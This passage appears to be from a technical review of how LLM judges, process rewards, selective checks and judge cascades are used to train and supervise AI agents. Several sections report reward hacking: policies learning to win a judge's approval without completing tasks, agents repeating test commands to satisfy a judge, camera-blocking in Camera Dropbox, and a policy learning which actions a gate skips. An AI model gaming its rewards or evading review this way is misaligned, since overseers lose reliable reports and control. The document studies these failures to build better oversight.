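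The policy's success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and finally 88.1% over three rounds. Choudhury didn't compare these gains with those from training on outcomes alone, so it isn't clear how much the step values contributed.

The main cost is the rollouts. The paper gives 10,000 per round in one place and 70,000 in another for what appear to be the same results. Either number is affordable for a small model in a text game. GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.51 per attempt as an agent on *OSWorld-Pro*, and at that price 10,000 rollouts would cost about $5,100 per round.

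Labelling steps from the results of several continuations, as in *AgentRM*, can need even more. With 16 continuations from every step, a trajectory of T steps needs about 16 × T × T/2 = 8T² additional steps, so the computation grows quadratically with trajectory length, as it does for step-by-step judging. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by collecting 16 complete trajectories per task, or 16T steps, and using the value model's own predictions to label the steps before the last. The last step's label is the actual result. Each earlier label combines the model's current estimate for that step with its estimates for the steps that follow and the final result.

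By this estimate, the continuation method needs T/2 times as many steps, or 50 times as many for a 100-step task. The measured difference was smaller because the tasks were short. The continuation method took 1.9 times as many tokens on a shopping task with at most 6 rounds, and 2.8 times as many on a navigation task with at most 20. The labels that took fewer tokens were also slightly better. On the shopping task, choosing the best of 64 attempts succeeded 74% of the time with them and 72% with the continuation labels. Xi and colleagues also used their value model as the reward to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on two tasks, and found that training was steadier than with other reward models.

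Value models are a poor fit for MONA, however little compute they use, because their labels credit an action with the payoff from a hack several steps later. Approval calculated by letting a frozen model finish the task has the same problem.

### When the policy learns the judge's mistakes

A judge that is accurate on existing trajectories can become inaccurate during training, because the policy shifts toward whatever the judge rewards. With a value model trained on 10,000 rollouts, Choudhury saw the agent's success rate rise to 82% and then, after about 400 updates, fall to 70%. The average predicted value rose throughout, so a developer who monitored only the reward would have seen steady improvement.

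Choudhury tried to detect the problem by training several value models on different parts of the data, expecting them to disagree once the policy began to exploit one of them, but all their scores kept rising. Retraining the value model on the new policy's rollouts did help, but it required collecting those rollouts.

*SeekJudge* measured the same effect by scoring every training rollout of Qwen3-VL-8B with OSWorld's scripts as well as with the judge that supplied the reward. The table shows how much the pass rate rose over 75 updates according to the scripts and according to the judge.

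| Judge used as reward | Rise according to the judge | Rise according to the scripts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |

The scripts did not confirm most of the improvement that CUAJudge measured. Some of the difference may not be reward hacking, because scripts can reject correct work. On another benchmark, a person reviewed 71 cases where scripts and a strong judge disagreed, and agreed with the judge in 48. But policies trained with CUAJudge did worse on the test tasks at the end of training than after the first 15 updates, so they had probably learned to get the judge's approval without completing the tasks.

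OS-Themis had the smallest difference, but its policies did no better on the test tasks. From the start, its pass rate was 17 points lower than the scripts', so it probably failed to reward many successful runs. A reward that is hard to exploit can still be too inaccurate for a policy to learn much from it, as in the Camera Dropbox experiments with a learned approval model.

How quickly a policy learns to exploit a flaw in its judge seems to depend on how often it triggers the flaw by accident. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model's verdict on the final answer to a problem was the only reward. The researchers deliberately built one judge to accept any answer that wasn't in the required box. The policy began to exploit this flaw at update 150, after the judge had wrongly accepted about 300 answers, or less than 1% of those generated by then. In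 another run against the same judge, the policy produced only five responses that could trigger the flaw in 76,800 attempts, and it never learned to exploit it.

Judging every step gives a policy many more chances to exploit a judge's errors. With 51,200 verdicts per update, a flaw that affects one step in a thousand would produce about 300 wrong rewards in six updates. The threshold at which such errors affect training may be different for agent steps, but a rare error that hardly lowers a judge's F1 could still have a large effect.

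Fixed rules can block some of the simpler exploits without another judge. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a judge that rewards an agent for repeatedly fixing and retesting its work, which the agent can satisfy by running the same test command several times. The researchers therefore added rules that detect patterns such as repeated commands and commands that do nothing. Each step gets −1 if it breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. Because the rules never give a positive reward, the agent can't earn anything by exploiting them. The rules need almost no compute, but they catch only the exploits that someone anticipated.

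For other exploits, the developer needs an independent check during training. OSWorld's scripts provided one for SeekJudge, but many tasks have no such scripts. For those tasks, an expensive judge could review a small sample of rollouts. In the example of 512 rollouts per update, having GPT-5.6 Sol judge five of them would cost about $7.40 per update, or $2,200 over 300 updates. That would be enough to detect a gap as large as CUAJudge's within a few dozen updates, provided the policy hadn't also learned to exploit Sol's errors.

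## Experiments that judge only some steps

A small judge lowers the cost of each verdict. A developer can also ask for fewer verdicts, but then has to choose which steps to leave unjudged. The simplest rule is a fixed interval, such as a verdict after every fifth step. This requires no knowledge of the task, but it places checkpoints without regard to what the agent is doing. A developer can instead place them at a finished subgoal, the end of the task, or an action that the agent can't undo, if there is a way to recognise these points. Another option is a gate, a cheap rule or model that runs on every step and selects the ones that need an expensive check.

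In the earlier 200-step example, judging every step with Claude Fable 5.2 cost $10.08 with caching and 500 tokens of reasoning per verdict. Judging every fifth step costs $3.62, which is more than a fifth of that because the judge still has to read the steps in between. If each step takes 90 seconds, however, the five-minute cache expires between verdicts, and rereading the history at full price costs about $33. Judging every step would then be cheaper because the cache wouldn't expire. Storing the cache for an hour avoids the problem and brings the total for judging every fifth step to about $4.80.

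### A coding agent that checks few of its steps

Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) tried all three rules in *SWE-VERIFIER*, using a coding agent that ran on the model MiniMax-M2.7. The tasks were the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. When a step was checked, the agent's model proposed several alternative actions, a judge scored them, and the agent carried out the one with the highest score.

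In a pilot, MiniMax-M2.7 was also the judge and chose among five candidates. Costs are multiples of the cost of the unchecked agent.

| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Fixing the bug | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Validating the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
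| Closing the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Checking only the closing steps solved the most tasks and added the least cost, while checking at fixed intervals did slightly worse than not checking at all. Zou and colleagues conclude that the choice of steps matters more than their number. The success rates are weak evidence for that, because every row except the first comes from a single run. Three runs of the unchecked agent had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so two single runs could easily differ by two points, and all the success rates fall within 1.6 points of each other. The pilot does suggest that checking 4% of the steps works about as well as checking all of them. The reported costs exclude running the 27-billion-parameter model that labelled the phases.

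Success clearly fell, to about 70%, in a variant of the pilot where the researchers told the agent that a judge would choose among its proposals and asked it to make them varied. The agent's workflow changed most around the move from exploring the code to fixing it. In the other versions, the agent didn't know about the judge and worked largely as it normally did.

The final system, SWE-Verifier, replaces the phase labels and the large judge with one small fine-tuned model, Qwen3.5-4B. This model scores the agent's proposed action from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the agent carries out the action. If not, the agent's model proposes alternatives, the small model scores all three candidates, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score.

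The training data came from 500 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At each step, the researchers had weaker and stronger models propose other actions, discarded near-duplicates, executed the rest, and recorded the results. GPT-5.6 saw these results when scoring the actions. The small model then learned from 30,000 scored actions across 6,000 steps to predict the scores without seeing the results.

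The next table shows results on all 500 tasks for MiniMax-M2.7 and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions were not in the training data. The rubric version writes a list of criteria before scoring an action.

| Method | MiniMax solved | Cost | DeepSeek solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Agent's model picks from three full runs | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
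| Every step, agent's model as judge | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Every step, untrained 4B judge | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Untrained 4B gate | 76.9% | 1.20 | 73.6% | 1.17 |
| Trained gate, score only | 76.9% | 1.05 | 73.2% | 1.11 |
| Trained gate with rubric | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

The rubric version fully checked 3.4% of MiniMax's steps, or about 1.6 per run. It gained 1.7 points, which is about nine tasks. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over three runs, which seems likely from the numbers, the gain is about 1.8 standard errors for MiniMax and 2.5 for DeepSeek. Neither gain is conclusive with so few runs, though every gated version beat its baseline on both agents.

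The gain from the score-only version is more doubtful. It checked 0.45% of MiniMax's steps, or about 100 steps per pass through the benchmark, which is roughly one check for every five tasks. Those checks would have to account for seven additional solved tasks. That is possible if the gate triggers a check exactly when a run is about to fail, but ordinary variation could produce much of the difference.

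The researchers also chose the MiniMax thresholds on 202 of the 500 test tasks, picked because their outcomes varied between runs. A check is most likely to change the result on those tasks, so the MiniMax figures may be optimistic. The DeepSeek result is more convincing because they used a threshold of 0.2 throughout without tuning it.

The cost figures all exclude the 4B model, although it reads and scores every step. Suppose it were priced like GPT-6 Luna and wrote 500 tokens per score. Scoring a 46-step run with 1,000 tokens per step would then cost about three cents with good caching. That is negligible for an agent whose tasks cost dollars, but it would double the cost of a three-cent task. The figures also exclude the time the agent spends waiting for a score before each action.

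### The cost formula

Zou and colleagues estimate the cost of a run with selective checks as

C = (1 − z) × {x[1 + αc(n − 1)] + y[1 + c(n − 1)] + c(x + βy)} + C_gate

Here x and y are the input and output costs of an unchecked run, c is the share of steps checked and n is the number of candidates. Cached input costs α times the normal input price, and the judge's output costs β times the agent's. z is the fraction of the run saved if better actions make it shorter. C_gate is the cost of deciding which steps to check.

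Suppose an unchecked run costs $1.00, with $0.80 for input and $0.20 for output. Let n = 3, α = 0.2 and β = 2, and assume that the run doesn't get shorter and the gate is free.

| Part of the bill | Every step checked | 5% of steps checked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's input | $1.12 | $0.816 |
| Agent's output | $0.60 | $0.22 |
| Judge | $1.20 | $0.06 |
| Total | $2.92 | $1.096 |

Checking every step would pay for itself only if it made the run 66% shorter, since $1.00 is 34% of $2.92. With 5% of steps checked, the run would have to be 9% shorter, or 3% if the judge were also free. The largest reductions in run length in the main test were 17% for MiniMax and 19% for DeepSeek, both with the agent's model judging every step. With the rubric gate, runs stayed about as long as before, so selective checking added a small cost and saved no money compared with an unchecked agent.

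The formula also underestimates the cost of rare checks. For the rubric gate on MiniMax, with 3.4% of steps checked and a free judge, it gives at most 1.07 times the baseline cost, even without a cache discount, but the measured cost was 1.09 times the baseline. For DeepSeek, the limit is about 1.09 and the measured cost was 1.13. This is probably because the formula uses the average rate for every checked step, while steps late in the run have a much longer history. A paid judge that is called only once, near the end, also has no earlier request to reuse, so it must read the whole history at full price. This may help explain why checking 4% of the steps in the pilot added 29% to the bill.

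### When a weak judge intervenes too often

More checks can also make an agent less successful. On the 202 tasks with variable outcomes, MiniMax solved 68.5% without checks. The score-only model raised this to 72.3% when it checked 0.5% of the steps. Success declined as the researchers raised the threshold, which increased the number of checks. When every step was checked, success was 67.2%, lower than with no checks.

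Zou and colleagues suggest that the training candidates, which came from several models and had near-duplicates removed, were too different from one another. In a live run, all three candidates come from the same model and may differ only slightly, so the small model could be good at spotting a bad action but poor at ranking three reasonable ones. When it served only as the gate and MiniMax made the choice, success was about one point higher at both thresholds tested, though results varied by two to four points between runs.

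In *SWE-Shepherd*, Dihan and Khan (2026) got similarly disappointing results from a judge that scored candidate actions at every step. Their agent ran on GPT-5-mini and attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 30 steps.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the judge | 57% | $0.029 | 15.2 |
| With the judge | 51% | $0.053 | 12.2 |

The researchers had trained the judge on more than 15,000 actions, which they scored by rules. An action earned credit for running without errors, opening a relevant file, editing the right file or improving the test results, and lost credit for repetition. These scores had little to do with success, averaging 0.489 in solved tasks and 0.482 in unsolved ones. The agent took fewer steps, apparently because the judge favoured actions that looked like direct progress, but more of its patches were wrong.

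A difference of six tasks in 100 could be due to chance, but the judge raised the cost by 83% with no sign of a benefit. A judge that intervenes at every step has a dozen chances per run to replace a good action with a worse one. Intervening only at selected steps reduces that risk, which may partly explain why SWE-Verifier did best when it intervened rarely.

### Checking intervals in mathematical reasoning

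The most systematic work on judging at fixed intervals uses mathematics problems, where a step is a paragraph of a written solution. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) varied how often a search uses a judge. The search writes B₂ alternative next steps for each of B₁ partial solutions, and the judge chooses the B₁ most promising results to keep. The search then extends these by g − 1 steps without judging before it branches again. The judge is therefore used at every step when g = 1, and only on complete answers when g equals the length of the solution.

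For solutions of L steps with T tokens per step, the compute is approximately

2 × B₁ × (L/g) × [T(g − 1 + B₂)P_g + αB₂P_v]

where P_g and P_v are the parameter counts of the solver and the judge, and α reflects how much work the judge does per call. With four branches, raising g from 1 to 3 cuts the judge's work to a third and halves the solver's, because the solver writes fewer alternatives.

The best interval depended on the solver. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a strong solver, scored about 88% on the MATH-500 benchmark when the judge checked every third step. Checking every step took four times as much compute and scored 87.5%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version did best with checks at every second step and got worse with checks at every fourth. Llama-3.2-3B, which has no special training in mathematics, did best on MATH-500 with checks at every step. A 7-billion-parameter judge checking every second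 step also beat a 1.5-billion-parameter judge checking every step when the budget was large, but not when it was small.

Chen and colleagues also found that more than half of the judge's scores changed by less than 1% of the scale over two steps, which means many of its calls added little. Agent actions may be less repetitive than paragraphs of algebra, and some can't be undone. The intervals therefore don't apply to agents, but the finding that a more reliable policy needs fewer checks probably does.

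Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, tried to turn such results into a theory. Their g runs from 0, for judging only the final answer, to 1, for judging every step. They assume that judging more often always makes the judge more accurate, that its cost grows in a straight line with g, and that the chance of success is log-concave in g, which in practice gives it a single peak. A fixed budget C then buys

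N = C / (C_gen + c₀ + c₁g)

solutions, where C_gen is the cost of writing one and c₀ + c₁g is the cost of judging it. Frequent judging improves the choice among solutions but leaves fewer to choose from. The paper's main theorem states that there is a threshold budget above which frequent judging wins and below which sparse judging does.

The trade-off is sensible, but the formula for the threshold doesn't make sense. Its result has units of one divided by a cost, so it can't be a budget. The formula also makes the threshold rise as frequent judging becomes more accurate, when it should fall. The paper defines its symbol for "difficulty" as the chance that a random solution is correct, so a high value means an easy problem, and the result means the opposite of what the paper says.

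The experiments don't support the theorem well either. The paper reports that judging every step wins on both easy and hard problems when the budget is large, but in its table, judging only the final answer did better on easy problems with a large budget, by 89.7% to 87.4%. Judging every step won on hard problems at both budgets. This suggests that the better method depends on difficulty rather than budget. That explanation also fits the results for strong and weak solvers better than the theorem does.

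### What happens between checkpoints

Suppose a judge checks every k-th step and an error is equally likely at any step. An error at a checkpoint is checked immediately, and one made right after a checkpoint goes unchecked for k − 1 steps. On average, the agent builds on a mistake for (k − 1)/2 steps before the next check, which is two steps for k = 5 and 4.5 steps for k = 10.

This gives a rough way to choose an interval. Let V be the price of a verdict, w the price of an agent step, and p the chance that a step contains an error. Per step, verdicts cost V/k and wasted work costs about pw(k − 1)/2. The sum is smallest at

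k = √(2V / (pw))

At the error rates that Fan and colleagues found in successful runs (3.8% to 14.0%), the best interval between checks is four to seven steps if a verdict costs as much as a step. If a verdict costs a tenth as much, the best interval is one or two steps. The calculation assumes that the judge catches every error at the next checkpoint and that the agent can return to where it went wrong. A less accurate judge would miss some errors at the next checkpoint, so they would take more steps to catch.

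That calculation doesn't apply to actions the agent can't undo. If harmful actions fell at random, four out of five would run unchecked with a check before every fifth action. A developer can cover many of these cases with little extra judging by listing the tools that delete data, send messages or spend money, and requiring a verdict before each use. The list won't cover everything, because a general tool such as a command line uses the same call for harmless and irreversible actions.

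Scoring at intervals also makes it harder to assign credit to individual steps in training. If one score covers five steps and one of them was wrong, training either discourages the four good steps along with the bad one or rewards the bad one along with the others. Outcome rewards have the same problem on a larger scale. The placement of block boundaries therefore matters, because a block that ends in the middle of a subgoal mixes two unrelated pieces of work and may make it unclear whether either succeeded.

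### Rewards at milestones

Rewards tied to finished subgoals avoid arbitrary boundaries, and some need no judge at all. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, used changes that the environment already reports, such as picking up an object in the household game ALFWorld. Their method, BEACON, splits each rollout at these milestones. If the agent reaches the milestone at step t_k, an earlier action at step t in that segment earns

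r_t = R × 0.95^(t_k − t)

where R is the reward for a milestone. An action ten steps before the milestone earns about 60% of R. Steps after the last milestone earn nothing. BEACON then compares each action with the average for rollouts that reached the same milestone, and adds the result to the usual outcome advantage. A later failure therefore doesn't erase the credit for an early success.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, average success on ALFWorld rose from 72.8% under GRPO, which rewarded only the outcome, to 91.4%. Success rose most on long tasks, from 53.5% to 92.9%, though a task counted as long if its shortest solution had more than seven actions. During GRPO training, 39% to 47% of rollouts reached a milestone without completing the task and earned no reward for the milestone.

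These gains are far larger than those from the step judges in the previous section, and calculating the reward takes almost no compute. But the method needs an environment that reveals its subgoals. Wang and colleagues also assume that an agent's earlier history hardly matters once it reaches a milestone. That assumption is reasonable for an agent holding the right object, but less so for a coding agent whose tests pass because of a careless edit that will break something else later.

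*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes a similar approach for artificial websites, where the training system can read the database behind each page. The system turns the task into a list of conditions, such as a created record or a correct field, and calculates Ψ, the weighted share of conditions that currently hold. For each step, the agent receives a reward proportional to the change in Ψ, minus a small penalty, with a further penalty if the action is rejected. It also receives a reward for completing the task. An agent that undoes its progress loses the reward it gained, so it can't earn more by completing the same subgoal repeatedly.

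On real apps, a model usually has to identify the milestones. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026), a large language model extracted them from a successful run of each phone task and revised them when the agent found a better route. A small text encoder then compared each of the agent's actions with the next milestone. The large model therefore runs only when there is a new successful run to learn from, and judging each step takes little compute.

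| Reward used in training | 3B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.1% | 32.8% |
| Outcome only | 26.7% | 39.7% |
| Every step | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| Milestones | 31.0% | 44.0% |

The table shows success rates on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks. The percentages are consistent with a test of 116 tasks, so milestones beat the next best reward by four or five tasks. The researchers stress the result on hard tasks, 19.0% against 14.3% for step rewards, but that difference appears to be one task out of 21. Another weakness is that the encoder receives a description of the action, not the resulting screen, so a well-described click that missed its target might still earn the reward.

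Milestone rewards can also lead agents to neglect the task itself. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), web agents solved 36.4% of validation tasks when subgoal rewards had a weight of 0.3, compared with 31% to 32% at weights of 0.1 or less. Weights above 0.3 made the agents pursue subgoals at the expense of the task. Zheng and colleagues guard against this by reducing the weight of milestones as training goes on.

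A preset list of milestones can fail to credit an agent that solves the task in another valid way. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each trajectory into groups of actions after the run, according to what the agent was trying to do at each point. A judge scores all the actions in a group in one request and then scores the group's contribution to the task. The reward for an action is the product of the two scores, so a correct click in a useless detour gets a low reward.

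Judging steps in groups gives each step its own score without a separate request. The method needs at least three requests per group and two for the whole trajectory, so a 50-step run with eight groups takes at least 26. On a benchmark of key good and bad actions by computer-use agents, it classified 81.3% correctly, compared with 77.7% for GPT-5 with the better of two standard prompts. However, the grouping relies on the agent's stated intentions, and the judge reads later actions in a group before it scores the earlier ones.

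### MONA with longer blocks

Because these rewards use hindsight, they can't serve as MONA's approval, which has to be a prediction. BEACON has the same problem, because it credits an action for a milestone that the agent reached later.

Scoring in blocks weakens MONA even if the overseer never sees an outcome. Suppose the overseer gives one score to each block of five steps, and training credits all five actions with that score. The first action is then rewarded for anything the next four do to raise the score, so the agent can learn a multi-step strategy within the block, as it would in ordinary reinforcement learning. Five steps would be enough for it to learn the two-step hack from the test-writing experiment.

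A hack of m steps fits inside a block of k steps if it starts at one of the first k − m + 1 positions. In a five-step block, a two-step hack fits from four of the five starting positions and a four-step hack from two. A hack longer than the block has to cross a boundary, and it gets no credit across that boundary. These fractions are not a safeguard, because an agent that can tell where a block begins could learn to start a hack early enough to finish it within the block.

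Farquhar and colleagues describe an intermediate version of MONA, in which the agent optimises the immediate rewards over the next M steps plus the overseer's approval at the end of them. As they lengthened this horizon in the Camera Dropbox grid world, the agent more often blocked the camera to collect its reward twice. A horizon of one step was enough for the intended behaviour when approval was accurate, but the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well when approval was noisy. Even with considerable noise, the agent performed strongly without hacking at some horizon.

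The safe horizon depended on how hard the hack was. In one variant, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A developer who knew the length of the shortest possible hack could use this to set a block length, but developers of real agents usually won't know it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

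Even if the length of the shortest hack were known, a shorter horizon would not guarantee that the agent avoids hacking. An agent with a horizon of M steps can still reach a longer hack by accident if the preparation for it happens to score well within M steps. A longer horizon also does not always improve performance. The paper gives a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a reward of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

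These experiments lengthened the horizon but still added approval at every step. They therefore show the danger of optimising across a block of steps, but they don't test giving one approval for many steps, which is the saving that would motivate it. The pilot runs in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* included a horizon of four steps and showed no hacking there either. But those agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and had learned too little for the result to be reassuring.

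The developer could reduce the number of approvals without lengthening the horizon by having the overseer score a random tenth of the steps and training only on those, with each action credited only for its own score. This discards nine-tenths of the training signal, so it makes sense only if rollouts cost much less than approvals. The choice of steps must also be independent of what the agent does. If a gate sent only suspicious actions to the overseer and gave the rest a default score, the policy could raise its reward by learning which actions the gate does not send for review.

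## Tests of cascades from cheap to expensive judges

A cascade keeps the cheap judge's verdict if that judge's confidence, such as the probability it assigns to its own verdict, reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the cascade sends the case to the expensive judge and uses that judge's verdict instead. The gate in SWE-Verifier works similarly, except that a low score leads the agent to propose other actions.

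### When a cascade saves money and when it improves accuracy

Suppose the cheap judge costs c₁ per case, the expensive judge costs c₂, and the escalation rate is p. Every case needs the cheap judge and a share p also needs the expensive one, so the expected cost per case is

c₁ + p·c₂

The expensive judge alone costs c₂. The cascade is therefore cheaper as long as p stays below the break-even rate

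p = 1 − c₁/c₂

On *OSWorld-Pro*, GPT-5.6 Luna cost as little as $0.03 per trajectory and GPT-5.6 Sol up to $0.82. At those prices, a cascade from Luna to Sol would cost less than Sol alone if it escalated fewer than 96% of trajectories. Escalating 30% would cost about $0.28 per trajectory. Halving Luna's price would reduce that by 1.5 cents, while lowering the escalation rate to 20% would reduce it by 8 cents. When the price gap is this large, a first judge with more reliable confidence estimates is worth more than a cheaper one.

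A cascade's accuracy depends on which cases each judge gets wrong. Suppose the cheap judge gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and the expensive judge gets 60 wrong, and the cascade sends the expensive judge the 200 cases on which the cheap judge is least confident.

| Situation | Cheap judge's errors in the 800 kept cases | Expensive judge's errors in the 200 escalated cases | Cascade accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
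| Low confidence marks the errors, and the expensive judge corrects most of them | 20 | 20 | 96.0% |
| Confidence is unrelated to errors | 80 | 12 | 90.8% |
| Low confidence marks the errors, but both judges fail on the same cases | 20 | 50 | 93.0% |

All three cascades cost the same, but only the one in the top row beats the expensive judge's 94%. A cascade can outperform its expensive judge only on the cases the cheap judge keeps, because it repeats the expensive judge's verdict on the rest. On the 800 kept cases, the expensive judge would have made 40 mistakes in the top row, twice as many as the cheap judge, but only 10 in the bottom row.

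### A guaranteed rate of agreement with people

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) showed how to set a cascade's thresholds so that its verdicts agree with people at a guaranteed rate. The judges in the paper pick the better of two texts, such as two chatbot answers.

The method needs a reliable estimate of the judge's confidence, but language models tend to be overconfident. On one benchmark, the probability that GPT-4-turbo assigned to its verdict differed from its accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points. The researchers therefore had the judge imitate several human annotators. They put a few examples of one annotator's choices in the prompt, asked for that person's likely verdict on the new case, and repeated this for up to five annotators. The confidence is the average probability of the winning verdict, so it is low when the simulated annotators disagree. This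 cut the average gap to 9.5 points for GPT-4-turbo and from 37 to 7.5 points for Mistral-7B, a much smaller model.

To calibrate the threshold, the developer needs a set of cases with human verdicts, usually 500 in these experiments. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold and counts how often the verdicts above it disagree with people. If k of n verdicts disagree, it calculates a cautious upper limit on the true disagreement rate:

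R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Here Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements among n cases if each case has probability R of disagreement, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 5 disagreements in 100 cases and δ = 10%, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 9%, which meets a target of 90% agreement but not 95%. The procedure lowers the threshold step by step as long as the limit stays within the target.

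For a cascade, it calibrates each judge on the cases that earlier judges left undecided, and divides δ equally among the judges. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, the cascade gives no verdict.

On a set of real chatbot conversations, GPT-4-turbo alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. A cascade from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5 to GPT-4-turbo met a target of 85% agreement in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, just above the 90% required by the chosen δ of 10%. GPT-4-turbo supplied only 17.5% of the verdicts. But the cascade gave no verdict on 37% of the cases, which would be a problem for a training method that needs a score for every step.

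The saving also depends on how many annotators the judges imitate. When they imitated one, the cascade cost 66% as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every case. When they imitated five, it cost 2.8 times as much as that baseline, and the share of cases with a verdict rose only from 61% to 63%.

The guarantee covers only the cases that receive a verdict, and it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of the splits, though at the 85% target it gave a verdict on only 55% of cases. A policy in training may produce cases that differ much more from the calibration set.

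### A cascade with a judge that writes no text

The largest recent test, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), uses JEV, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each permitted answer and generates no text. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 verdicts, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. At those prices, running JEV first costs less than using GPT-6 Astra alone, even if 99% of verdicts are escalated.

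Both models had to pick the better of two answers. JEV judged each pair in both orders, and the cascade accepted its verdict if the probability, averaged over the two orders, was at least 0.9. The researchers had chosen this threshold using 96 other pairs. RewardBench contains mostly ordinary comparisons of chat, safety and reasoning answers, while JudgeBench contains difficult questions with an objectively correct answer. In a later live test on two new sets of difficult questions, the researchers chose stricter thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99.

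| Test pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Both (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31% | 41% |
| Live test (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

On the 1,610 pairs, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of the cost. The saving shrank on harder questions because JEV's confidence was low more often. In the live test, the cascade matched GPT-6 exactly but saved only a quarter of the cost.

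The combined cost of 41% is higher than the 32% that the formula gives for an escalation rate of 31%. The formula is nearly right within each benchmark, but it underestimates the combined cost because JudgeBench pairs cost more to judge and the cascade escalated them more often. A developer should therefore set c₂ to the average price of the escalated cases, which may be well above the average for all cases.

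The gain in accuracy depends partly on using GPT-6 as the comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol was about one point more accurate than GPT-6 across the benchmarks, at half the price. In a retrospective test, a cascade from JEV to Sol was about as accurate as Sol alone (91.2% versus 91.1%) at roughly a third of the cost.

The first judge in a cascade needs informative confidence scores as well as a low price. When Li and colleagues replaced JEV with GPT-4.1 mini, which is also far cheaper than GPT-6, the new judge's confidence was so uninformative that the cascade had to escalate about half of the RewardBench pairs and 92% of the JudgeBench pairs. On JudgeBench, the cascade saved less than 2% of GPT-6's cost.

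JEV's confident verdicts were also wrong more often when the wrong answer was written more elaborately (7.9%) than when the right answer was (1.5%). An agent's long, polished explanation of a bad step might likewise make a judge confidently wrong, and the cascade would then not escalate the case.

A cascade can lose too much accuracy if its threshold is chosen using too few labels. For a cascade from JEV to Sol, the researchers selected a threshold of 0.7 using 96 pairs, only 32 of which came from JudgeBench. On the JudgeBench test pairs, this cascade was 4.8 points less accurate than Sol. The researchers also simulated two ways of choosing a threshold to keep the loss of accuracy within two points. When they used the average loss in the sample, the cascade exceeded that limit in 40% to 50% of simulations. When they required a cautious estimate of the loss to stay within two points, it exceeded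 the limit in about 5% of simulations with roughly 100 labels.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports less favourable accuracy results. It tested cascades that start with JEV or Perplexity's Decider, a similar model, and fall back to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The cascades rated essays, dialogues and other answers against written criteria, on nine datasets with human labels.

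The researchers collected JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets. When the three language models judged these 84 cases, 242 of their 252 verdicts (96%) repeated JEV's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the judges' errors had been independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with an expected 48%. A cascade accepts the first judge's confident verdicts, so it would not escalate these errors, and escalating them would rarely correct them.

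As a result, the cascades added little accuracy. Even when the researchers chose the threshold with hindsight, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. When they chose thresholds on separate data, cascades that started with JEV did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine sets in the main test. More expensive fallbacks, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, didn't change the result. But on seven of the nine sets, a cascade from JEV matched the best language model at less than half its cost.

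Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of the criteria that differ from the majority or average of the human ratings. On data with several human raters, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of JEV's 72 confident mistakes.

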